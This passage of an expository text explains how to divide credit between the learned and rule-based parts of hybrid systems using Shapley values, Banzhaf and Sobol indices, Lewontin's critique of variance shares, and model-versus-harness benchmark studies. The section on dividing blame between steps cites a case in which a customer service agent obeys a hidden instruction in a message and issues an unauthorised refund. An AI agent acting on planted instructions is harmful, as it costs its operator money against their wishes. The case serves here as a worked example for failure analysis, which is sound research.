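In the hiring example, the four conditions leave only one answer. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) describes how to split a total into what each part achieves alone and what appears only when parts combine. The module alone adds 0.19 and the rules alone add 0.018. Together they add 0.99, so the remaining 0.782 requires both. The rules are a null player in the first piece, so the module gets all of the 0.19. Likewise, the rules get all of the 0.018. In the joint piece, neither part achieves anything without the other, so they are interchangeable and symmetry gives each of them 0.391. By linearity, the pieces can be added, so the module gets 0.19 + 0.391 = 0.581. By the same reasoning, when a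 system has more parts, those that a joint piece requires share it equally.

So 79% of the total (0.782 out of 0.99) is joint, and the company has split it evenly. That split comes from the symmetry axiom, not from any experiment on the hiring system. Someone who thought the first stage of a process deserved more credit than the second could reject it without getting any fact about the system wrong.

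Linearity is the most disputed of the four. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game theory textbook that describes it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player condition. They also show that dropping linearity allows a method that gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among everyone else. In the hiring example, that method would put the module at 50% with either baseline. If every rule counted as a separate part, it would put the module at 1/41, or 2.4%, the same share as counting parts gives. Linearity is therefore useful because it makes the values depend on the size of each part's effect.

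A company might reply that it has only one system, so it has no reason to care how values behave when different systems are added together. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, partly answers this by showing that the axioms single out Shapley's formula even when applied only to a given game, the smaller games made by leaving out some of its players, and sums and differences of these. The company would still have to accept a principle about these artificial combinations, but not about every conceivable system.

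### One rule or forty

The calculation so far treats the 40 rules as a single player. The company could instead list them as 40 players, making 41 with the module. Suppose that if even one rule is missing, the system picks at random from the shortlist. The module then adds 0.972 only when it comes last, which happens in 1 order out of 41. In the other 40 it adds 0.19. Its average contribution falls to 0.209, and its share from 59% to about 21%.

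Nothing about the system has changed, including who gets each job. The joint piece is still 0.782, but 41 players now share it equally instead of two, and 40 of them are rules.

The fall depends on the assumption that the rules are useless until the last one is in place. If each rule instead moved the score an equal step towards its final level, the module would on average join when half the rules were present, and its share would stay at 59%. Real scoring rules probably lie between these extremes, since dropping one rule out of 40 may well leave most hires unchanged.

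Other lists of players raise the module's share instead. The company might keep an identical copy of the rule set as a backup. If the two copies count as separate players, the module comes first in only a third of the orders and adds 0.972 in the rest. A vendor who wanted the learned part to look big could also list the module as 40 components that work only together, as the layers of a neural network might.

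| Players on the list | Learned share (lottery baseline) |
|---|---|
| Module; rule set | 59% |
| Module; 40 rules that work only together | 21% |
| Module; rule set; backup copy of the rule set | 72% |
| 40 parts of the module that work only together; rule set | 96% |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. The axioms take a list of players and a score for each set of them as given, and constrain how the total is divided within that list. None of them links the values for a list of two players to the values for a list of 41. Symmetry even works against such a link, because it gives interchangeable players equal values, whether each player is a whole stage or a single line of code.

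Researchers who use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions have met the same problem with the model's inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two inputs and add a third that is always identical to the second. The Shapley values of the original inputs change, even though the model's predictions do not. The researchers note that if one input is a protected characteristic and another matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a product of three numbers that each change from 0 to 1. Applying the method to all three at once gives each number a third of the credit. Applying it first to one number and the product of the other two, and then splitting the product's share between those two, gives the first number half the credit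 and the others a quarter each.

A group of players can be merged into one. *The Shapley group value* (2014) defines a group's value as what it would get as a single player, and *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) contrasts this with adding up the members' separate values, which ignores how much they depend on one another. The 40 rules get 41% when merged and 79% when their separate values are added. If the question is how much depends on the learned part as opposed to the rules, two players seem the natural choice, because the question names two. A manager deciding which rules to delete needs each rule listed separately. Because the choice of players depends on the purpose of the measurement, a published share is hard to interpret without the list of players.

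### The Banzhaf index

The earlier count for the EEC's Council, in which Belgium was pivotal in 6 of 32 combinations, used a rival method, the Banzhaf index. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a player adds to each set of other players, but it gives every set the same weight. The Shapley value gives every *size* of set the same weight, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains. With two players the methods agree, so the module again gets 59%.

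With 41 players, the two methods give very different results. The Banzhaf index treats each rule's presence as a coin toss, so all 40 are almost never present together, and the index nearly always measures the module's effect when some rules are missing. The module's value is 0.19 and each rule's is practically zero. These values don't add up to 0.99 because the Banzhaf index does not satisfy efficiency. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) attributes this to the index's fixed weights. Counting the rules separately therefore lowers the learned share to 21% by the other method, but raises it to almost 100% by the Banzhaf index if the company rescales the values to add up to 100%.

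The Banzhaf index has an advantage for regrouping players. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), it is the only index in its family that always gives two merged players the sum of their separate values. But this guarantee doesn't cover the other players. If the company merged its rules step by step into a single set, the module's value would rise from 0.19 to 0.581, so the index still depends on the chosen list of players.

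### Agents built from modules

Some of the most detailed uses of the method on working systems involve *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test called CapaBench for agents with four modules, which plan, reason about the current situation, choose the next action and reflect on mistakes. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four by default. The researchers tried all 16 ways of assigning the modules to either this model or a different one, and recorded how often the agent succeeded. They did this for nine models, all since superseded, on seven kinds of task.

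The results for one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show how much the shares depend on the task:

| Task | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.660 | 0.069 | 0.798 |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.071 | −0.008 | 0.598 |
| Online shopping | −0.004 | 0.019 | 0.056 | −0.009 | 0.062 |

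The action module gets 83% of the gain in theorem proving but only 12% in operating a computer. Anyone reporting a single percentage for the module would have to state which mix of tasks it averages over. The module's share in a hiring system could likewise differ between sales jobs and engineering jobs.

All four modules are learned, and the baseline for each is another language model, so the values measure the benefit of replacing Llama with Claude in a given role, not how much the agent depends on having that role filled. To test how much the choice of baseline mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-control task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline. The values changed, but 92% of model pairs kept the same ranking for the reasoning module, and 86% did for the action module. For the reflection module, 58% did, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

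Shares can also be negative or exceed 100%. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five additions to an agent: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a short block of written instructions. On a set of questions that required looking up facts, with a small Llama model, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177. Planning had −0.029 and memory had −0.016, meaning that on average each made the answers worse. The five values add up to 0.164, so tool use accounts for 108% of the net gain. Liu instead reports 70%, which comes from ignoring the minus signs when adding up the values. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but neither is what most people would understand by a share.

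The low average for structured reasoning, 0.028, combines positive and negative effects. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to one with tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. These are differences between single runs, and Liu cautions that none of the largest reversals is statistically reliable on its own.

The shares in Liu's experiment describe how five pieces of human-written text divide the gain over a bare language model. The model, which is the learned component, was not one of the players. It ran in all 32 combinations, including the one with no additions, so the shares would add up to 100% however much of the work it did. One of the five pieces, the block of instructions for tool use, also contained the command for submitting an answer. Agents without that block lost both the tools and the command,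 and Liu warns that its value reflects both.

### Dividing blame between steps

The players can also be the steps of a single run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a customer service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful step, but the decision to pay caused it. Shah's program tests a step by going back to it, letting the same language model choose again, and running the agent forward many times to see how often the bad outcome recurs.

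An agent that goes back to an early step also makes all its later choices again. Looking up the order might be harmless, but redoing it gives the agent a second chance to refuse the refund, so the lookup appears to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome.

Testing one step at a time works when a single step is to blame. But some failures need two mistakes, and the measured effects then add up to far more or less than 100%. If the other mistake stays in place, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the effects add up to about 200%. If the agent also redoes the other step, it will usually get that step right anyway, so each mistake looks almost irrelevant and the effects add up to about zero. The Shapley value averages over these situations and assigns half the responsibility to each mistake.

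Shah tested the program on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Each of those steps had a 30% chance of going wrong when repeated, so repeating both would still lead to failure 9% of the time. The reduction in the chance of failure to be divided is therefore 0.91, or 0.455 for each step. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 by sampling, and almost nothing for the third step. This is good evidence that the program calculates Shapley values correctly, but it can't show that an equal split is the true division of blame, because the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, as it did for the module and the rules.

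For a sequence of steps, the baseline is whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, list three options: a random action, the action of some fixed reference program, or another draw from the same agent. They show the difference with a small computer game where a player must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. When the baseline is random actions, nearly every step gets similar credit because a mistake at any point could ruin the attempt, although the credit tapers off after the door. When the baseline is a program that always walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps beyond the door get almost no credit because the program would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the steps in the first room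 that the program would have got wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the values measure credit relative to the baseline, not in absolute terms.

### What the number is good for

Supporters and critics of the method disagree mainly about how much the uniqueness result proves. *Compositional RL* (2026), which treats whole language models as the players in a team, cites the four axioms as its reason for taking the Shapley value as the *definition* of how useful a model is to others, "rather than one heuristic among many". Sundararajan and Najmi think the uniqueness result is "meaningless" because the calculation can be set up in so many ways. The result holds once someone has fixed the players and the score for each set of players, but researchers fix these differently and get very different answers.

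One common way of dividing credit fills in a missing input by averaging over past cases that match the known inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to an input the model never uses, because that input tends to vary with one the model does use. The model they trained to predict the progress of diabetes did not use seven of its ten inputs, but the averaging approach gave credit to all seven. An owner who estimated a module's share from old records, without rerunning the system, could make the same mistake.

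They propose stating the baseline openly and replacing each missing input with its baseline value, so that unused inputs get zero credit. They also prove a uniqueness result for this version, using two further axioms. The baseline can then be chosen to suit the question. Someone refused a loan might want to know only about things they can change, so the comparison should leave their age as it is. An engineer investigating a sudden change can compare the system with its earlier state. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* similarly traces a change in the results of a system that matches advertisements to searches to the volume of searches and the demand for advertising. Where no baseline is clearly best, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over several. For the hiring module, publishing both 59% and 22%, each with its baseline, would be more informative than an average.

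It also helps to report the joint effect before dividing it. With the lottery as the baseline, the company could say that the module alone adds 19 percentage points, the rules alone add 2, and 78 appear only when both are in place. With the older filter as the baseline, the figures are 4, 51 and 29. These figures stay the same if the rules are listed as 40 players that work only together, because that changes only how the joint points are divided. For larger systems, researchers can use *interaction indices*, which measure how much more, or less, a group of parts achieves together than its members would separately. But the number of possible groups grows very fast. Liu's five components have 26 combinations of two or more, and 41 separate parts would have about two trillion. The largest joint effect among Liu's components, between tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, was 0.175,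 with a margin of error from 0.004 to 0.352.

Shapley values may be most useful for deciding what to repair or upgrade, because testing the change can reveal a bad guess. Yang and colleagues built agents using the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. These mixtures beat the best single model on four of the seven tasks and equalled it on two. In mathematics, the mixture solved 83.8% of problems, fewer than the 86.6% solved by Qwen 2.5 when it was used for all four modules.

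Kumar and colleagues explain that such a guide can fail because a Shapley value averages over many hypothetical replacements, while a person who acts on it will make only one. The hiring company would not see a change of 0.581 in any experiment in the table above. Replacing the module with a lottery makes a difference of 0.972 with the rules in place and 0.19 without them, so 0.972 is the relevant figure for a company that intends to keep its rules. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, report a similar failure with an agent that manages a portfolio of shares and learns from its results. When they assigned credit to its modules by a formula that combined Shapley values with two other methods, the agent did worse than when every module got the same credit.

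## How much of the variation in decisions comes from the learned part?

Ablations and Shapley values compare a complete system with versions in which one or more parts are replaced. Variance decomposition instead examines how results differ between cases while every part is running. *Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures that spread. If a learned component gives applicants very different scores, and their final results rise and fall with those scores, the component accounts for much of the variance.

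### A 10% weight

An employer might calculate each applicant's result as

final score = 0.9 × rule score + 0.1 × learned score

and tell applicants that the assessment is 90% rules. Suppose the rule score runs from 0 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned score runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) Multiplying a score by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. The rules therefore contribute 0.9² × 1² = 0.81, and the learned score contributes 0.1² × 20² = 4. If the two scores are independent, the total variance is 4.81, and the part with the 10% weight supplies 83% of it.

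The learned score would also have more influence than the rule score on who is accepted. If both scores follow a bell curve and the employer accepts everyone with an above-average result, the learned score alone would give the same decision as the full formula for 87% of applicants. The rule score alone would agree with the formula for 63%, and a coin toss would agree for 50%.

Most of this comes from the units. If the employer first rescaled both scores to have the same spread, the learned score would supply only 1.2% of the variance, which is less than its 10% weight because the calculation squares the weights. With the original units, the two parts would contribute equally if the learned score had a weight of about 4.8%. A stated weight is hard to interpret unless the employer also publishes how much each score varies.

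### First-order and total indices

Many systems do more than add up scores. For these, analysts often use two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X*ᵢ the output of part *i*, and *X*₋ᵢ the outputs of all the other parts. The first-order index, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines it, is

*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*)

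Here E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average outcome among cases in which part *i* gave the same output. The index is the fraction of the variance explained by knowing only that output.

The total index, which *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) credits to Homma and Saltelli, starts from the opposite position. It is the fraction that remains unexplained when someone knows the output of every part *except* part *i*:

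*T*ᵢ = 1 − Var( E[*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*)

The total index includes all the interactions that involve the part, while the first-order index includes none. When the parts vary independently, the difference *T*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ therefore measures how much of the variance comes from the part's interactions with others, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains. The two indices are equal only if the part's effect is added to that of the rest. The employer's formula adds the learned score's effect in this way, so both indices for the score are 83%.

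In the hiring example, the outcome is 1 for an applicant who gets the job and 0 for anyone else. To be hired, an applicant must be on the module's shortlist, which has a 5% chance, and have more points under the rules than four shortlisted rivals, which has a 20% chance. The example assumes these are independent, so the chance of being hired is 1% and the outcome's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

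If we know only who is on the shortlist, the expected outcome is 0.2 for those people and 0 for everyone else. The variance of these expected outcomes is 0.0019, or 19% of the total variance. If we know only which applicants could beat four shortlisted rivals, the expected outcome is 0.05 for them and 0 for the others, and the variance of these expected outcomes is 4% of the total.

| | First-order index | Total index |
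|---|---|---|
| Learned module | 19% | 96% |
| Hand-written rules | 4% | 81% |

The remaining 77% comes from interaction between the two parts. Both total indices include it but neither first-order index does, so the company could correctly report 19% or 96% for the same module. Splitting the interaction equally, as the Shapley value does, would give the module 58%. In extreme cases, such as an exclusive-or rule, both parts have first-order indices of zero even though the outcome depends entirely on them.

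Estimating the indices usually requires running the system many times. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes the standard procedure. An analyst draws two tables of random values, with one row per trial and one column per part. The analyst then copies the first table once for each part, replaces that part's column with the matching column from the second table, and runs the system on every row of every table. With *N* rows per table and *p* parts, this takes *N*(*p* + 2) runs. A thousand rows would need 4,000 runs if the company counted the module as one part and its 40 rules together as another, and 43,000 if it counted each rule separately.

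Swapping one column at a time is also a form of ablation, where the baseline for each case is the part's output from another case chosen at random. The total index is half the average squared change in the outcome, divided by the outcome's variance.

These interpretations depend on the parts varying independently. Suppose the employer's two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both increase with experience. The first-order index is then 91% for the learned score and 55% for the rule score. These add up to 146%, so they can't be shares of one total. The rule score's index is so high mainly because the rule score helps predict the learned score. The total indices fall to 45% and 9%, below the first-order ones, so the difference between the two kinds of index no longer measures interaction. Reporting either 91% or 45% for the learned score without mentioning the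 correlation would mislead people, although both figures are correct.

### A decisive part with no variance

A learned component can be essential to every decision and still account for none of the variance. Suppose a lender's fraud model gives every applicant a risk score of 0.2, and a rule refuses anyone who scores above 0.3. Everyone passes, and other rules decide who gets a loan. Both of the model's indices are zero because its output never varies. But if the model had given everyone 0.4, the lender would have refused them all.

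Variance decomposition measures the model's *actual influence*, meaning what it changes as it now behaves, but not its *potential influence*, meaning what it could change if it behaved differently. A result of zero would reassure an applicant who wanted to know whether the model had treated people differently last year, but a lender couldn't use it to estimate how much damage a faulty update could do.

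Geneticists have the same difficulty. A gene may be essential to a trait but account for none of the variation in it because everyone in the population has the same version. Geneticists' long debate about what shares of variance mean applies well to software.

### Lewontin's objection

A trait's *heritability* is the fraction of its variance in a population that goes with genetic differences. Some people had argued that because IQ scores were highly heritable, spending more on education would do little to raise them. The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought this confused two questions. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a paper from 1974, makes an argument that has roughly these steps:

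1. When causes work independently, each one's contribution can be measured. If two men lay bricks for a wall, one can count the bricks each man laid.
2. When causes interact, a single result cannot be divided between them. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.
3. Researchers therefore ask a different question, about how far differences in each cause account for differences in the result across a population.
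4. The answer depends on which combinations of causes are common in that population. The variance that appears to come from the environment depends on people's genes, and the variance that appears to come from genes depends on their environments.
5. So the shares describe one population at one time. They cannot predict what would happen if somebody changed a cause, unless the effects of the causes simply add up.
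6. The available experiments suggest that effects often do not add up. When researchers raised fruit fly larvae of different genetic types at three temperatures, the types that survived best at one temperature often did worse than others at another.

Lewontin concluded that an analysis of variance is not an analysis of causes and urged geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

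The fourth step is easy to check with the phone company's discount, which depends on a customer's age and churn score. Suppose 30% of customers meet the age condition and 30% have a high enough score, independently of age. The model's first-order index is then 23%. If the company attracts younger customers, so that 90% meet the age condition, the index rises to 86%, even though the model and the rule are unchanged.

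Lewontin also pointed out that removing one source of variation can increase the total. If the phone company reviewed only customers aged 45 or younger, age would no longer explain any of the differences in who gets the discount. But the variance would rise from 0.082 to 0.21, because the model would decide every case. So age's 23% share is not the amount of variance that would disappear if everyone were the same age.

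Even a large and accurately measured share can fail to show how a cause works. In one of Lewontin's examples, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the people they turn away earn less. "Economic success" would appear heritable in an analysis of variance, although changing employers' behaviour would break the connection. A hiring model's scores could have similar indirect effects. If recruiters helped high-scoring applicants complete their forms, those applicants might earn more points under the hand-written rules, and some of the variance attributed to the rules would actually come from the model.

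### One decision and many decisions

The second and third steps of Lewontin's argument separate a question about one result from a question about a population. *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019) recounts how the psychologist Donald Hebb had illustrated the problem in 1958. Hebb wrote that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is like asking how much a field's width contributes to its area. A field 30 metres wide and 40 metres long covers 1,200 square metres, and no part of that area is due to the width alone.

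In a *collection* of fields, however, width accounts for all the differences in area if every field is 40 metres long and the widths vary, and length does if only the lengths vary. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook figure, illustrates this with two groups of rectangles.

Hiring one person in the worked example is much like multiplying two sides to get an area. The successful applicant had to make the shortlist and then beat the other four people on it, and would not have been hired after failing at either stage. There is no obvious answer to which stage contributed more to that person's success. Across the 100 applicants, the first-order and total indices measure how much the differences in each stage explain the differences in who gets hired, but they cannot be applied to any one applicant.

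Tredoux, who defends heritability research, objects that even a single rectangle's area can be divided between its sides. The logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the sides, so a side of 4 contributes more than a side of 3. But the resulting shares aren't usable, because they depend on the unit of measurement. If the sides are 3 and 4 metres, the longer one supplies 56% of the logarithm of the area, but only 51% when the same sides are measured in centimetres. Logarithms do work well for a population of rectangles, because changing the units adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves the variance and the shares unchanged.

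Some single results have parts that can be calculated separately. Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) begins with a particle accelerated by gravity and electricity. Classical physics has one law for calculating the gravitational force from the masses and another for calculating the electrical force from the charges, so the two forces can be compared. The employer's weighted formula resembles this case because a rule score of 4 adds 3.6 points and a learned score of 70 adds 7. In the hiring example, the shortlist and the rules do not each produce a separate part of a hire, so they cannot be compared in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* lists Sober among the defenders of Lewontin's criticism.

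### Replies to Lewontin

The philosopher Robert Northcott agrees that analysis of variance is a poor measure of how strong a cause is, but not that single results can never be apportioned. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

E(*C*₁ & *W*) − E(*C*₀ & *W*)

where E now stands for the size of the effect, *C*₁ is the cause as it actually was, *C*₀ is a stated alternative, and *W* is everything else, which stays the same. In an invented example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertiliser grows to 85 units. With average fertiliser it would have reached 55, so the fertiliser made a difference of 30. A normal breed with the same expensive fertiliser would have reached 80, so the breed made a difference of 5.

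This is the same comparison as an ablation, with *C*₀ as the baseline. Northcott suggests that single cases seem impossible to divide because people tacitly compare the plant with one that has no genes or no environment. Neither plant would grow, so each cause gets credit for the whole height. A less extreme baseline can give the two causes different strengths. Similarly, an applicant could learn that last year's filter would have shortlisted them too, while last year's rules would have picked someone else. This is useful information about one decision, but it doesn't divide the decision into shares that add up to 100%.

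Northcott's plant example also shows how a sound variance share can mislead someone deciding what to change, even without any interaction. Across the nine combinations of three fertilisers and three breeds, fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance in height. A farmer might be able to afford either a little more of the expensive fertiliser or a complete switch to the modified breed. In Northcott's figures, the extra fertiliser would raise the average height by 3 units and the new breed would raise it by 5. The variance share is a poor basis for this choice because it reflects existing differences between the plants, not the effects of the two changes.

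The philosopher Neven Sesardic goes much further in defending variance shares. In *Making sense of heritability* (2005), he argues that measuring the separate contributions of heredity and environment to psychological differences is both possible and useful. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, examines an earlier version of his argument, in which he maintained that a finding limited to one population can still be about causes. Oftedal accepts this, because the claim that a difference in one thing makes a difference to another *in a given setting* is causal, though limited. Oftedal also agrees that such findings can help researchers decide which possible causes of cancer to study further.

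Oftedal is less persuaded by Sesardic's claim that estimates can be extended to similar populations, because it is hard to know whether two complicated environments are similar. Sesardic also thought it was not especially rare for effects to simply add together. Oftedal finds little evidence either way for complex human behaviour, but notes that experiments on simpler traits in plants and animals have often found interactions.

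The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the size of the interactions is partly a question for experiment. If they are small, a share describes its population well and is more likely to hold in other populations. Lewontin preferred a *norm of reaction*, a table or graph showing how each genetic type turns out in each environment. Nobody can make a full one for people, because the same person cannot grow up several times. Software can be copied exactly, so researchers can run the same learned component in many surroundings and measure the interactions directly.

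### AI models and the programs around them

AI agents are well suited to this kind of experiment. An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, or scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. The harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model.

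To compare the effects of models and harnesses fairly, researchers need to try every model in every harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) did this in *MedicalHarness* with five models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient records. They ran each pairing three times on every task, for 8,025 attempts in all.

For each group of tasks, they calculated an average score for every run and split it into parts. A model's effect is its average across all harnesses minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is its average across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects. The rest is the difference between repeated runs of the same pair. Squaring each part and summing over all runs gives its contribution to the total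 variation.

Averaged over four groups of tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. A total index counts the interaction in full for both, which raises the model's share to 70% and the harness's to 24%. On the long patient records, the harness alone accounted for 25%, or 40% with the interaction. On complex data tasks, which the agents rarely completed, repeated runs accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

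Public leaderboards have many more results, but teams choose which combinations to submit. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal.

| Data | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
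| SWE-bench Verified, all runs (Bulut) | 53% | 38% | 9% | not separated |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs (Bulut) | 81% | 14% | 5% | not separated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs (Bulut) | 88% | 8% | 4% | not separated |

The 38% share for harnesses on SWE-bench Verified is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. When a model and a harness appear only together, the analysis cannot separate their effects. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs where every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. The harness share dropped to 14%, though with so few runs it could plausibly be between 2% and 39%.

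Leaving in two faulty records would have distorted the results even more, increasing the interaction variance more than fivefold. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its detailed file listed every task as failed. The other had a reported score of 52.8%, but its file listed 89.8% of tasks as failed.

The interactions in Bulut's data are small but statistically clear. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's harness, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that harness, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. Even so, adding a model's effect to a harness's effect predicted the success rates of untried pairs to within about 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the average of the same model's other runs predicted them just as well.

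The apparent size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Bulut measured ability by the logarithm of the odds of success, so effects that multiply the odds become additive. Suppose a basic agent succeeds half the time, a better harness doubles its odds and a better model quadruples them. The harness alone raises the success rate from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points. With the better model, the harness raises it from 80% to 89%, a gain of only 9. The harness and model therefore interact when success is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured by the logarithm of the odds. Wang and colleagues used ordinary scores, so their 12% for interaction and Bulut's 4% or 5% are not directly comparable.

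### Which models and harnesses to compare

Lewontin's point about populations applies to these results too. The SWE-bench Verified runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, a period of very fast progress, and their success rates range from 0.4% to 79.2%. When the models in a collection differ this much, the model will account for a large share of the variation. The differences between two current models are much smaller.

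In some comparisons of similar models, changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test of scientific work, moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points. Replacing a smaller version of HY4 with the full one in the same harness raised the score by 5.1 points, and using HY4 instead of a DeepSeek model in another harness raised it by 6.0. Some of the gain from changing the harness came from avoiding timeouts, but *DeltaScience* still found a gain of 8.6 points after excluding the runs that timed out.

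*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that tested three models in four harnesses on 15 customer service tasks. In the harness that let models call tools directly, the best and worst models were one task apart. Changing the harness made a difference of three or four tasks for each model. With only 15 tasks, each attempted once, this is weak evidence about the exact size of the effects, but the same harness was the worst for all three models.

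In other comparisons, the model appears to matter more than the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites the Agents' Last Exam test, in which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8. Twelve results usually span a wider range than five, but if both sets came from the same bell curve, the range would typically be only about 1.4 times as wide. Here it is 3.4 times as wide. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harness settings on AI research tasks and found the same ranking of models in each.

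The shares also depend on what counts as variation. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before calculating their shares, which removed differences between easy and hard tasks. *DeltaScience* kept these differences, and task difficulty accounted for 52.3% of the total variation. Differences between complete agents, with models and harnesses combined, accounted for 15.9%, and the remaining 31.8% was noise and cases where an agent did unusually well or badly on a particular task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), differences between tasks, differences between whole benchmarks, and unexplained variation together made up about 82% of the total. A company could make its model's share look much smaller by including variation that neither the model nor the harness causes.

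Even the measured interaction between one model and one harness can depend on which other models and harnesses are compared. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.62 points higher in the Goose harness than predicted from the model's and the harness's separate averages. When the researchers left another model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation, the figure fell to 1.92, although GLM-5.3-Flash's own results had not changed.

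A harness's share is not exactly the share due to hand-written rules, because some of its functions use the model. In the medical experiment, a harness could ask the model to summarise its earlier work, and the effects of that summary counted towards the harness. On the two groups of tasks where Wang and colleagues checked for an answer, the harness mostly affected whether a run produced one at all. The proportion of runs that did so differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points for the same model, while scores on questions that every harness had answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

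## How much information passes from the learned part to the decision?

Variance is awkward to use when the outcome is a name, such as that of the person hired, because names have no average. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, can measure uncertainty about names and categories as well as numbers. In a hybrid system, it can measure how much of the information needed to work out the decision comes from the learned component.

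The uncertainty of an outcome is its *entropy*, in bits. If the possible values *y* of an outcome *Y* have probabilities *p*(*y*), then

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each of 100 applicants is equally likely to get a job, the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. This is between six and seven because six questions that each halve the field can pick out one person from 64, and seven can pick out one from 128. Entropy is lower when one outcome is much more likely than the others. If a lender approves 95% of applications, there are only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each decision.

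*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The last term is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that correlation mostly detects straight-line relationships, whereas mutual information is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent.

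### Two lenders with identical records

Mutual information measures association, which is different from influence. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high incomes and half have low ones. A model reads each applicant's income and labels those with high incomes good risks and those with low incomes bad risks. The lender's software approves everyone with a good label. A second lender has the same model and the same mix of applicants, but its software approves everyone with a high income under a hand-written rule and stores the model's label without using it. The mutual information between label and decision is the same at both lenders, although the label influences the decision only at the first.

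Both lenders have the same records, in which income, label and decision always agree. The mutual information between label and decision is one bit at each lender, even though the second lender's model has no influence on its decisions.

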